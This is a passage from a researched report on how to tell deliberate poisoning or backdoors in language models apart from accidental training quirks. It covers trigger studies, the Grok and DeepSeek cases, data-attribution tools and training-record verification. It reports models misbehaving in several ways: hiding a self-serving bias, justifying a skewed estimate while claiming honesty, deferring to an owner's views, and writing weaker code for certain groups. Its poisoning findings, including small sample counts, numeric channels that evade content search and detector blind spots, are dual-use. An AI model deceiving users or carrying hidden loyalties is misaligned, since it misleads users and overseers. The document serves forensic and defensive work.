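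This damage can appear only in response to something that looks very like a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model answered general questions normally. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, although nobody had trained it to give bad advice about fishing trips. None were misaligned when the user was on a road trip. Dubiński and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor "learned incidentally from training data rather than inserted on purpose". They think ordinary development could produce the same pattern, because developers who let a few bad examples into training usually mix them with many more good ones.

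Odd triggers can also come from data with nothing harmful in it. When researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) attributes such errors to developers assembling fine-tuning data from separate datasets. If one dataset happens to pair a style of question with a kind of answer, the model learns the pairing.

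Finally, a model may favour its maker because it knows who made it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when the user was considering OpenAI, and it usually did not disclose this influence. OpenAI's models showed no such bias. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found that models paired pleasant words with their own names and unpleasant words with their rivals' names. When the researchers told a model that it was one of its rivals, its preference usually switched to that rival. They found similar effects in the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek.

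Neither study shows that anyone planted these preferences. Anthropic publishes guidance on how Claude should relate to the company, so Claude's bias may be an unintended result of training Claude to follow that guidance.

### The Grok incidents

Elon Musk's company xAI had to explain political favouritism or fixations in its chatbot, Grok, three times in 2025. In February, Grok briefly refused to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed the prompt without asking for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about other subjects, including a baseball player's salary. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, which it said had circumvented its review process (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering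 for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025).

According to xAI, someone deliberately made both changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company adds to each conversation. Editing the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so if xAI is right, neither change was a training-time compromise. Anyone with the weights can test this explanation by running the model without the prompt.

The public has only xAI's word for who was responsible. CNN reported that the company did not identify the employee behind the May change. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that someone deleted many of the offending replies and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

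The July episode looked more like a loyalty in the model itself. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and watching it search for Musk's posts on the subject before it answered. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which contained no instruction to do this. When he asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran a broader search and compared the arguments. Willison guessed that no one had intended this behavior, and that Grok took Musk's views as a guide to its own because Musk owned the company that built it.

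Four days later xAI gave much the same explanation, and added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This account is easier to believe than the two about employees, because outsiders could read the model's reasoning and repeat the test. But only xAI could check whether anything in training had rewarded Grok for deferring to Musk. The behaviour would have looked the same to a user either way. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites what appears to be this episode in arguing that the danger is real.

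### DeepSeek-R1 and the word "Tibet"

The best-known candidate for a politically triggered flaw comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security firm CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike ran the published weights of DeepSeek-R1 itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. It wrote 50 coding tasks and paired each with 121 descriptions of whom the code was for. One description left out both the type of organisation and any place or political group, and the others combined the two. CrowdStrike ran every pairing five times, for a total of 50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 tests per model.

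When the prompt contained no trigger words, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable. That rate is ordinary, since one Western open model scored 16%, according to *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025). The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt specified "an industrial control system based in Tibet". CrowdStrike calls this rise "almost 50%", but it is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline. Rounding doesn't fully explain the difference, because even an unrounded baseline of 18.5% would give a rise of only 47%.

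Each description had 250 tests, so the Tibetan control system's rate of 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, where the baseline rate would predict about 48. If the baseline also comes from 250 tests, and the tests are independent, a simple calculation suggests that about two of 120 harmless descriptions would show a rise this large by chance. This result is therefore weak evidence by itself. The political pattern is more persuasive, because CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet all led to significantly less secure code. But Uren suspects the firm of picking its most striking figure, and points out that it gave no comparable rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other Tibetan organisations.

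Another language model scored the programs. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code on a sample of 85 programs that a person had also scored. Random scoring errors would tend to make a real difference look smaller. However, if the word "Uyghur" in a program influenced the model's scoring, it could create a false difference, and CrowdStrike does not report hiding such words from the model.

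CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek added training steps to comply with Chinese law, that the model learned to associate certain groups with something bad, and that this association made its behaviour worse in general, as in emergent misalignment. The first step has some support, because DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. The censorship training therefore evidently affects coding tasks. CrowdStrike does not report testing the other steps, and says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

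This caution soon disappeared from the political debate. Congressman Darin LaHood told Politico that the research showed the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security". Uren notes that the technical findings do not entirely justify this claim.

### Booz Allen and the US government persona

In May 2026 the US contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130% when the prompt said the code was for a US government agency. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose by 20% or less, Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

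The effect on Qwen3-Coder is three times the size of CrowdStrike's, but it is probably based on much less data. According to the technical appendix to *What's in America's Code?*, Booz Allen carried out 3,389 runs but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because of refusals. Those runs covered five models and many combinations of task and description, with each scenario repeated at most 15 times. If the 130% comes only from the task in the example prompt, an administration console, it is based on at most 15 programs on each side.

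The choice of control is also a problem, because the headline figure compares a prompt that mentions a US federal agency with one that mentions nobody. Small changes in wording can affect the security of generated code, which is why *The Language of Security* (2026) tests prompts that differ by a single grammatical element. Booz Allen also tested other descriptions, including a Chinese government agency and a football fan club, but does not publish their vulnerability scores. Readers can't tell whether Qwen3-Coder reacted to the mention of the United States, to the mention of a government, or to the longer prompt.

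Booz Allen's controls for refusals are better. It asked for the same tools twice, once for use against China and once for use against Russia. It writes that the Chinese models refused the request aimed at China "in all cases" and accepted the one aimed at Russia. That seems inconsistent with its own chart, in which average refusal rates on tasks concerning China run from 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 80% for MiniMax. But a smaller difference between the two requests would still point to content rules about China.

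One run suggests how a rule against military work might damage code without anyone intending it. MiniMax cited such a rule in its reasoning, then wrote a missile-telemetry program anyway, with six references to software components that did not exist.

Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. It is less careful in the headline of its press release, which says that the models "produced and obfuscated vulnerable code". Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services. The firm wants the government to ban the models. A buyer can avoid a model that writes insecure code without proving intent, but anyone accusing a state of sabotage has to prove it.

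Official testing has not settled this question. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers another Chinese model's abilities, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, but not whether the model writes worse code for particular customers.

### What the trigger and the harm suggest

A random string is hard to explain as an accidental trigger, because nothing in ordinary training data would teach a model to react to it. "Tibet" is much easier to explain as an accident, since Chinese censorship already singles the subject out. Investigators should test which related terms have the same effect. If the model writes worse code for every group that the censorship rules cover, those rules are the likely source. If it writes worse code only for the internal name of one American defence project, and not for similar names, somebody probably chose that name as a trigger.

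Accidental triggers can be specific, though. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations. When they told the model to format its answers as Python code, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned, compared with less than 0.4% without that instruction. An investigator who had not seen the training data could easily have mistaken the instruction for a deliberately planted trigger. Deliberately planted backdoors also often respond to altered versions of their triggers, so a trigger that works in several forms is not proof of an accident.

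The harm itself may be more informative. A saboteur wants a flaw that the sponsor can exploit and the customer will overlook. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, a payment program for a Tibetan financial institution exposed secret values, but the code was invalid and wouldn't run, so a spy would gain little from it. In another, DeepSeek-R1 built a website for Uyghurs and left the administration page open to anyone. A spy could use that, but so could anyone else, and the customer might well notice. The same subtle weakness recurring in many otherwise competent programs would be much more suspicious.

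Investigators should also present the trigger and then ask about an unrelated topic. Dubiński and colleagues found that when a cue sets off accidental misalignment, the model misbehaves broadly and can give dangerous advice and extreme opinions on unrelated topics. A backdoor built for espionage would work without such broad misbehaviour, which would make it easier to detect. Anyone could run this test on DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, and the result would bear directly on CrowdStrike's explanation. But finding broad misbehaviour would not rule out sabotage, since a saboteur who slipped insecure code into the training data might cause emergent misalignment as a side effect.

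### Signs of concealment

Flaws that look like good code are weak evidence of concealment. Developers train models to produce convincing programs, so a model's accidental flaws tend to look convincing too.

A misleading explanation from the model is also weak evidence of a deliberate implant. Betley and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the number of spots on all the world's giraffes, and told it that an estimate below 40 million would send money to a good cause. The summary of its reasoning starts at 54 million and works down to 36 million, with repeated claims that the figure was honest. Nobody had planted a preference about giraffes. If a model favours a government while denying it, investigators learn that its explanations are unreliable, but they learn little about how the preference got there.

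Concealment by people is stronger evidence of intent. A false description of a dataset, or a log erased after the first complaint, suggests that someone had something to hide. The cause could still be carelessness or embarrassment, and the deletion of Grok's replies is consistent with both. An accurately labelled dataset with a named owner and an ordinary purpose makes an accident more likely.

### Retraining and sister models

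Once investigators have traced the behaviour to a suspect dataset, the developer can retrain the model without that data. Murray and colleagues did this with Tülu 3, whose developers released all its training data, and took the resulting fall in unwanted behaviour as evidence that the data had caused it. One retrained model is not enough, because results vary by chance between training runs. Dubiński and colleagues trained several models to adopt a hidden Hitler persona, changing only the random seed. In response to one prompt, some never identified themselves as Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time.

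Retraining can identify a cause, but the cause may be innocent. If DeepSeek removed its censorship data and its model then wrote better code for Tibetans, this would support CrowdStrike's explanation without showing whether anyone had intended the flaws. An accident would be hard to believe if removing 300 examples from an otherwise ordinary dataset eliminated the whole effect, each example paired the trigger with the same exploitable flaw, and nobody at the company could say what the examples were for. Normally only the developer can run these experiments, and for a very large model it may be able to afford to repeat only the last stages of training.

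Outsiders can more easily compare the suspect model with related models that share some of its data, methods or ancestry. CrowdStrike found that a smaller model, made by training Meta's Llama on DeepSeek-R1's answers, often showed even more extreme biases than R1. This suggests that a model can pick up bias by training on another model's answers. It does not independently confirm that the bias was implanted deliberately, because the smaller model may have inherited an accidental one.

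Kimi K2.5, from a different company, is subject to the same Chinese law as Qwen3-Coder and refused 32% of Booz Allen's politically sensitive tasks. Its code did not get worse for the US government, so censorship alone is not enough to produce the effect. Qwen3-Coder's result could come from sabotage, from a quirk in Alibaba's data, or from the small number of runs. If all four models had shown the same large effect, a common source such as censored web text would have been more likely, although a single poisoned web page could also reach several developers.

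The identity switch that Lehr and colleagues used is an easier check. Investigators can tell the suspect model that another company built it and repeat the test. If its favouritism moves to the new company or country, the preference probably comes from the identity the model has been given. If the favouritism doesn't move, it must have another cause, which could be biased data just as well as an implant.

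## Tracing the behaviour to a training stage and to particular data

If the investigators still suspect sabotage, they need to find out how the behaviour got into the weights. They can test the saved checkpoints to learn roughly when it appeared, and search the training data for examples that may have taught it. It makes sense to test the checkpoints first, because that usually takes less work and can narrow the search of the data.

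### When the behaviour appeared

Suppose the developer of the coding model saved 1,000 checkpoints. The investigators test the 500th. If it already writes flawed code for the US government, they test the 250th next, and if it doesn't, they test the 750th. Each test halves the remaining range. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, about ten tests are enough to find two neighbouring checkpoints, the first without the behaviour and the second with it. Programmers use the same method to find the change that broke a program.

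Each test requires many programs, though, and can give the wrong answer. After one wrong answer, the search continues in the wrong half and never returns to the correct one. With 200 programs in each condition, the test misses the behaviour about one time in five and raises a false alarm up to one time in twenty. If five of the ten checkpoints tested have the behaviour, the chance of ten correct answers is 0.8⁵ × 0.95⁵, or about 25%. Using about 600 programs in each condition would cut both error rates to roughly 1% and raise that chance to about 90%.

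Halving also assumes that the behaviour stays once it appears, which it may not. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a half-trained model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, then continued its training on clean data. The backdoor slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. One version faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. If investigators test a checkpoint where the behaviour has weakened, they will wrongly conclude that it arrived later. A safer plan is to test perhaps 30 evenly spaced checkpoints first, plot the strength of the behaviour, and use halving only within a stretch where it clearly rises.

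The behaviour may also surface at a later stage than the one in which someone planted it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that behaviour planted in pre-training was rare at that stage and emerged after fine-tuning on clean data. Investigators who search checkpoints for the behaviour could therefore blame the wrong stage, and might suspect the fine-tuning staff when a stranger had put poisoned data on the web. To guard against this, they can fine-tune copies of several pre-training checkpoints on the same data, from a source they trust, and test each copy for the behaviour.

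Even a correct date for when the backdoor began to work marks only the end of the period in which the poisoned documents that caused it could have appeared in training. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor began to work once the model had been trained on enough poisoned documents, wherever in training they came. The documents between the two neighbouring checkpoints may have brought the total to the amount needed, but others could be scattered through all the earlier training data.

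Investigators can also date a change by measuring how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and looking for a jump. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, joined the first half of one training run to the second half of another, and the join stood out clearly. If the final checkpoint is clean and the released model is not, somebody changed or replaced the weights after training, and there is no point in searching the training data.

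### Faults inherited from another model

The first checkpoint may already show the behaviour if the developer started from another organisation's model. The investigators should then run the same test on that upstream model and on other models built from it. If they all write flawed code for the US government, the compromise probably predates the developer's work, and the relevant records belong to someone else, possibly in another country. If the upstream model does not show the behaviour, the compromise probably came later, although this test could also miss a backdoor that surfaces only after fine-tuning.

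All of this requires knowing what the upstream model was. Companies rarely record how they alter the open models they download, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). Cisco's toolkit compares two models' architectures, weights and tokenizers (the components that split text into tokens) for signs of a shared origin.

*Models don’t have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, August 2026), a paper from Cisco and the firm VAIL, tests such methods on NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA's documentation shows that it built some of these on weights from Alibaba's Qwen, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own. To see whether an outsider could still detect the difference, Cisco and VAIL found the most similar models in a catalogue for each Nemotron model and counted how many were Qwen models. Cisco compared weights, using 184 models,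 and VAIL compared behaviour, using 1,159.

| Origin of the Nemotron models' weights | Qwen share of most similar models, by weights | Qwen share of most similar models, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order, so traces of ancestry can survive further training and a change of publisher. But that order is based on group averages, and an investigator usually has one suspect model. The Qwen share measured from the weights ranged from 7% to 33% both among models built on Qwen and among those built on NVIDIA's own weights, so a suspect model with a 20% share could belong to either group. Comparing the suspect directly with one candidate parent may work better, but the study did not measure how often that gives the right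 answer.

Models can also resemble each other without sharing weights. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which might explain why even the models built on NVIDIA's own weights behave somewhat like Qwen, but Chang and colleagues can't tell whether it does. They treat similarity as a reason to investigate, and call one model the descendant of another only when they have documents, a check of the actual checkpoints or an authoritative outside analysis.

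They also warn that a model's descent from another shows only how a fault could have been passed on. Nothing in their study suggests that any of these models is compromised. But if someone found a backdoor in a Nemotron model built on Qwen, the publisher's nationality would be weak evidence of where the compromise happened. It could have happened at Alibaba, at NVIDIA, or on a web page that Alibaba's scraper collected.

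### Estimating the influence of each example

Once they know which data to search, the investigators would ideally remove one example, retrain the model, see whether the behaviour weakens, and repeat this for every example. Nobody can afford that. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the result without any retraining:

influence(z, t) = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and t is the bad output, such as one flawed program. L is the loss, which is high when the model finds a text unlikely. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z would respond to a small change in each weight, so it describes how z pushes the weights during training. ∇L(t) is the same list for the bad output. The Hessian, H, describes how the gradients change as the weights move, and its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push from z into an estimate of how far the weights shifted.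 The raised T means to multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results, which gives a single number. A large positive number means that training on z made the bad output more likely, so z is a suspect.

This calculation is difficult because H and the gradients are so large. H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with seven billion weights it has about 49 billion billion entries. Practical methods approximate the calculation without writing H out, but they still need a gradient for each training example, and a full gradient is as long as the list of weights. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, report that an influence-function method took 20 hours to examine 5,000 examples for a model of this size, even with a shortcut called LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. The computer ran out of memory when they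 trained all the weights or moved to a 70-billion-weight model.

In one test, influence functions were about as good as chance at finding the training examples behind a backdoor. Li and colleagues poisoned 250 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples and used each method to rank all 5,000 by their influence on a bad output. Between 4% and 6% of the top 250 in the influence-function ranking were poisoned, depending on the model, while random selection would have given 5%. Influence functions did far better at finding examples that had introduced false facts into a model. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival technique, but they also cite several earlier studies that found influence functions unreliable on large networks.

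Their own technique, representation-gradient tracing, uses the model's internal activity instead of its weights. For each training example, it records one layer's activity at the end of the prompt and the direction of change in that activity that would make the start of the answer more likely. It does the same for the bad output, then ranks the training examples by how closely their records resemble the bad output's. The records are short because a layer's activity at one token takes only a few thousand numbers to describe.

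Of the same 5,000 examples, the 250 that the method ranked highest were at least 99.7% poisoned for all three models tested. In a related test with harmful answers, the method took 22 minutes, compared with 20 hours for influence functions, and it still worked well on the 70-billion-weight model. It can also pick out the words that matter within an example, which could save an investigator a lot of reading. When the researchers taught a model that the chemical symbol for silver was "Na", the method highlighted "Na" in the training examples responsible.

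These scores come from an easy case. One example in 20 was poisoned, and all the poisoned examples had the same trigger word and kind of altered answer, so it isn't surprising that their records looked alike. Similarity between records also doesn't show what would happen if an example were removed, so the investigators would still need to retrain without the top-ranked examples to establish cause.

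### Working back from a bad output

Many developers don't keep gradients, and some of the most useful methods don't need them. *Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) presents a method for tracing one observed failure back to the poisoned data that caused it. The method clusters the training data by its estimated effect on the model, discards the clusters unrelated to the failure, and repeats until only the suspect data remains.

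Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, tried that method on models that complete programmers' code. It missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack. They think it failed because poisoned code resembles ordinary code and doesn't form a cluster of its own. Their alternative, CodeTracer, needs only the fine-tuning files and one report of a bad completion. It works in three steps:

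1. A separate language model reads the bad completion and writes a "fingerprint", a structured description of the flaw. This includes the type of vulnerability, the unsafe code in its simplest form, an explanation of why it is dangerous, and disguised versions that would do the same thing.
2. Another model converts the unsafe snippet, and every function in every training file, into lists of numbers that are similar when the code does similar things. Each file gets the score of its best-matching function, and CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the highest scores.
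3. The language model compares each of the 500 files with the fingerprint and answers yes or no to whether the file contains the same unsafe behaviour.

Gao and colleagues mixed poisoned files into 80,000 clean ones from public repositories. They usually used 20 poisoned files, but used 140 for one attack that makes seven variants of each. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files across eight attacks and three kinds of vulnerability. Tracing one bad completion took 47 seconds and cost 33 cents. CodeTracer missed no more than 5% in two further tests where the attacker knew how it worked and tried to evade it.

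It also wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files per run. Gao and colleagues correctly round this to a false-positive rate of 0.00, since 72 out of 80,000 is 0.09%. But in every test with 20 poisoned files, more of the flagged files were clean than poisoned. An investigator who treated every flagged file as sabotage would accuse many programmers who had only been careless.

The likely reason is that CodeTracer looks for files that contain the flaw, and honest programmers write flawed code too. One of the three vulnerabilities was switching off the check that a website is genuine, which programmers sometimes do to get past an error message. A clean file with this flaw looks much like a poisoned one, and may also have contributed a little to the model's behaviour.

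After Gao and colleagues removed the flagged files, the attacks' success rate fell from between 17% and 89% to 3% or less. This shows that the flagged files included the cause, but not which of them were responsible. To narrow it down, the developer could retrain the model with different subsets of the flagged files removed. A person could also read all the flagged files, since 60 or 90 files would take perhaps a day.

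CodeTracer depends on an honest report. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that someone could fabricate a bad completion to mislead the analysis, and suggest that a person review each report first. In a case that might end in an accusation against a state, investigators should reproduce the completion on the preserved weights before they trace it, because a false flag could otherwise lead them to an innocent programmer's files.

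### A few documents among a billion

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for this kind of search, but searching pre-training data would produce too many false positives. In a dataset of a billion documents, a detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean documents would flag about a million of them.

Poisoned documents may make up only a tiny fraction of the training data. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, planting 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's data to teach it to write gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, with 13 billion weights, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

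If the detector in the example catches all 250 poisoned documents, about one in 4,000 of the documents it flags is poisoned. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the detector could wrongly flag only one in four million clean documents. CodeTracer wrongly flagged between one in 3,200 and one in 1,100.

Gibberish is easy to teach and to notice. Souly and colleagues also got a model to switch languages, but nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough to plant a subtle preference for one government, or to compromise a model much larger than 13 billion weights. If it takes thousands, the investigators' odds improve only slightly, because with 5,000 poisoned documents the same detector would still flag 200 clean ones for every poisoned one.

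Gao and colleagues also tested CodeTracer with eight million clean files, and it still missed no more than 2% of the poisoned ones. Only 500 files reach the final step, so it can't wrongly flag more than 500, however large the dataset. But it misses any poisoned file outside those 500. When they cut this limit to 250 in the smaller dataset, the share of poisoned files it missed rose to between 5% and 9%. In a billion documents, thousands of clean files could match the fingerprint better than the poisoned ones do, which would keep the poisoned files out of the final step.

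Knowing when the behaviour appeared is of limited help in finding the poisoned documents. With 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, each interval contains a million documents, and the detector would wrongly flag only a thousand of them. But if the 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through training, most intervals contain none, and investigators might read a thousand flagged documents to find one that is poisoned.

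One document may be enough to get started, however. If it contains a rare string that works as the trigger, an ordinary text search will find every other document containing that string with little effort. Investigators who already know the trigger should try this first. The search won't help much if the trigger is any sign of US government work, because such signs appear in millions of innocent documents. In that case, investigators can look for near copies of the document they found, or for others from the same source.

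### Data that looks harmless

Searching the training data by content works only if the data that caused the behaviour looks suspicious. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found a case where it doesn't, which they called subliminal learning. They told one language model, the "teacher", that it loved cats, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They deleted anything that wasn't a number or a separator, then fine-tuned a second model, the "student", on the sequences. The student started naming the cat as its favourite animal.

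CodeTracer would fail on data like this. The fingerprint would describe a fondness for cats, and no file would match because the files contain only numbers. Human reviewers would also find nothing to object to, even if they looked at the right file.

More recent work suggests that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models and found that the effect depended on LoRA, which trains an add-on instead of all the model's weights. The preference did not pass to the student if the add-on was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The right size differed between animals, and no size worked for dolphins.

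The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one test, the researchers used Qwen's default system prompt while training a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. With that prompt, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. Without a system prompt, the figure was never above about 13%. When the researchers used a ChatGPT prompt for both training and testing, it reached 98%. Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way to pass on a trait. A competent intelligence service would therefore probably want something more reliable. However, their evidence comes from models with no more than about eight billion weights and mostly concerns favourite animals. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through a service whose methods OpenAI does not disclose.

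Training data that looks harmless can change a model's behaviour even if subliminal learning turns out not to matter. The 200 economics answers that pushed GPT-4.1 to the right on crime were mild and read as harmless. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, raises the concern that attackers will improve on such effects. It suggests that developers take extra care with data generated partway through training, and use it only after recording and vetting its origin.

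Even when a dataset's content reveals nothing, investigators can test its effect by retraining the model without it. Influence functions and representation-gradient tracing don't rely on suspicious wording either, so in principle they could identify a harmless-looking file. But the near-perfect scores came from poisoned examples that openly displayed the bad behaviour, and may not carry over to data that looks harmless. It would also be hard to convince a court that a file of random numbers caused the behaviour. A record of which model generated the numbers, and what instructions it had, might be stronger evidence.

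### Checking that the records are true

Every method so far assumes that investigators have the data the model was actually trained on. A developer with something to hide, or an insider who controls the files, could hand over a cleaned-up copy. To address this, Choi and colleagues proposed "proof of training data", a way for a developer to convince an outside verifier that particular data produced particular weights.

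The developer gives the verifier a transcript of the training run, which contains the data, the code and the checkpoints. The scheme has to be in place before training starts because it fixes the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. The developer calculates both from hashes of all the documents. Changing one character in one document would produce a completely different order, so the developer can't easily invent another dataset afterwards that fits the same run.

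The verifier then checks whether the checkpoints fit the data. Models predict a text unusually well just after they have trained on it, and the effect fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure it like this:

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where d is a document and W is a checkpoint. If the transcript is true, memorisation of each batch of data should peak at the checkpoint that immediately follows it. A false checkpoint, made by blending two real ones, fails this test. The verifier needs to sample only 1% of the data, which adds about 1.3% to the computing cost of the original run. For any segment that still looks suspicious, the verifier can repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next and compare the results. They won't match exactly, because of small variations in the hardware, but they should be close.

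An investigator could also use the memorisation test on a suspect web page. If the 400th checkpoint predicted the page much better than the 399th, the model probably trained on it between the two, even if the developer's records don't show it. A jump for one page would be weak evidence because the scores of individual documents vary a lot, but similar jumps for 50 related pages would be hard to dismiss.

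The scheme can catch a developer who hides a large dataset or submits the records of a different training run, but it can't yet catch a backdoor. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code amounting to 5% of the data in one segment of a small model's training, and the verifier could detect it. The added code came to about 25 million tokens, compared with 420,000 for Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests miss small data additions and small edits to the weights, and don't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. They tested the scheme only on models with up to a billion weights, and describe it as a first proposal that offers no guarantee.

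The checks also require the developer to show the verifier its data, code and weights, which few companies would willingly do for a foreign government. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer that both sides trust.

To catch small additions, the developer would need to record every document as training happens, in a form nobody can alter later. Forethought recommends this and thinks companies will more likely than not be doing it by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic. It suspects that the leading companies now audit their finished models but don't keep such records or reliably prevent someone from swapping the weights. Investigators of a compromise today could therefore search the whole dataset they were given without learning whether it had ever contained the poisoned documents.

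## Finding out who put the data or change there

Suppose the developer's records are sound, and the investigators have found the files that taught the coding model to write flawed programs for the US government. They can now ask who registered the website, who uploaded the file or whose account edited the dataset. How much they learn depends mostly on how the change reached the developer. (In the table, a commit is a recorded change to a software project's files.)

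| Route | Typical traces | Who holds them | How soon they disappear | How far they usually lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web page or code repository | Domain registrations, hosting payments, account histories, commits | Registrars, hosting companies, code platforms, web archives | Public copies can last for years, login records perhaps weeks or months | An alias or a company |
| Data vendor or labelling firm | Worker accounts, task assignments, payments | The vendor, its subcontractors, banks | Payment records last for years, login records much less | A worker's account |
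| Upstream model | Upload history, hashes, training records | The other developer and the site that hosts its model | Published weights tend to survive, but nobody may have kept the training records | Another organisation, where the search starts again |
| Intrusion | Logins, malware, network traffic | The developer, its cloud provider, security firms | Computer memory and traffic within hours, logs within weeks or months | A stolen account and a rented server |
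| Insider | Access logs, approvals, messages, unexplained income | The employer, banks, phone companies | Company logs whenever someone deletes them, bank records after years | A named employee, but not a motive |

### Public web pages

Poisoning a web page takes little money. The jailbreak text that reportedly entered DeepSeek R1's training data was the work of one private person, Pliny the Liberator, who took credit for it, so nobody had to trace the culprit. Banerjee and Aarne's account of this relies on *Poison in the Pipeline*, a post that Pliny co-wrote. The account needs checking, because a chatbot that can search the web might find such a text there without having trained on it. Anyone could check by running DeepSeek's published weights offline. If the account is right, investigators can't treat a successful web poisoning as a sign that a state was involved.

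An operator who wants to stay hidden may still leave traces by running many sites. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. In *Portal Kombat* (2024), VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, found that the sites shared a server address in Russia, a page structure and external links, and that they mostly copied material from Russian news agencies and pro-Russian social media accounts. It then linked the network to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. That is good evidence about who built the sites, but it does not show that a government directed the company.

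It is less clear whether the network has changed any AI model. In *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), Hershkovitz warns that the network's material has entered open sources such as Wikipedia, where developers may scrape it. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the network in about a third of their answers. Alyukov and colleagues disagreed in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025). They tested four chatbots and found disinformation in only 5% of the answers and references to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites in 8%. They think chatbots cite such sites mainly when reliable sources have written little on the subject.

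The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked about 15 false claims that the network had promoted, and phrased some of its questions as a propagandist might. Neither study shows a training-time compromise. When a chatbot links to a Pravda page, it probably found the page by searching the web. To show that the network had changed a model's weights, someone would have to test the model without web access and, ideally, compare it with one trained without the network's pages.

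### Jia Tan and the XZ backdoor

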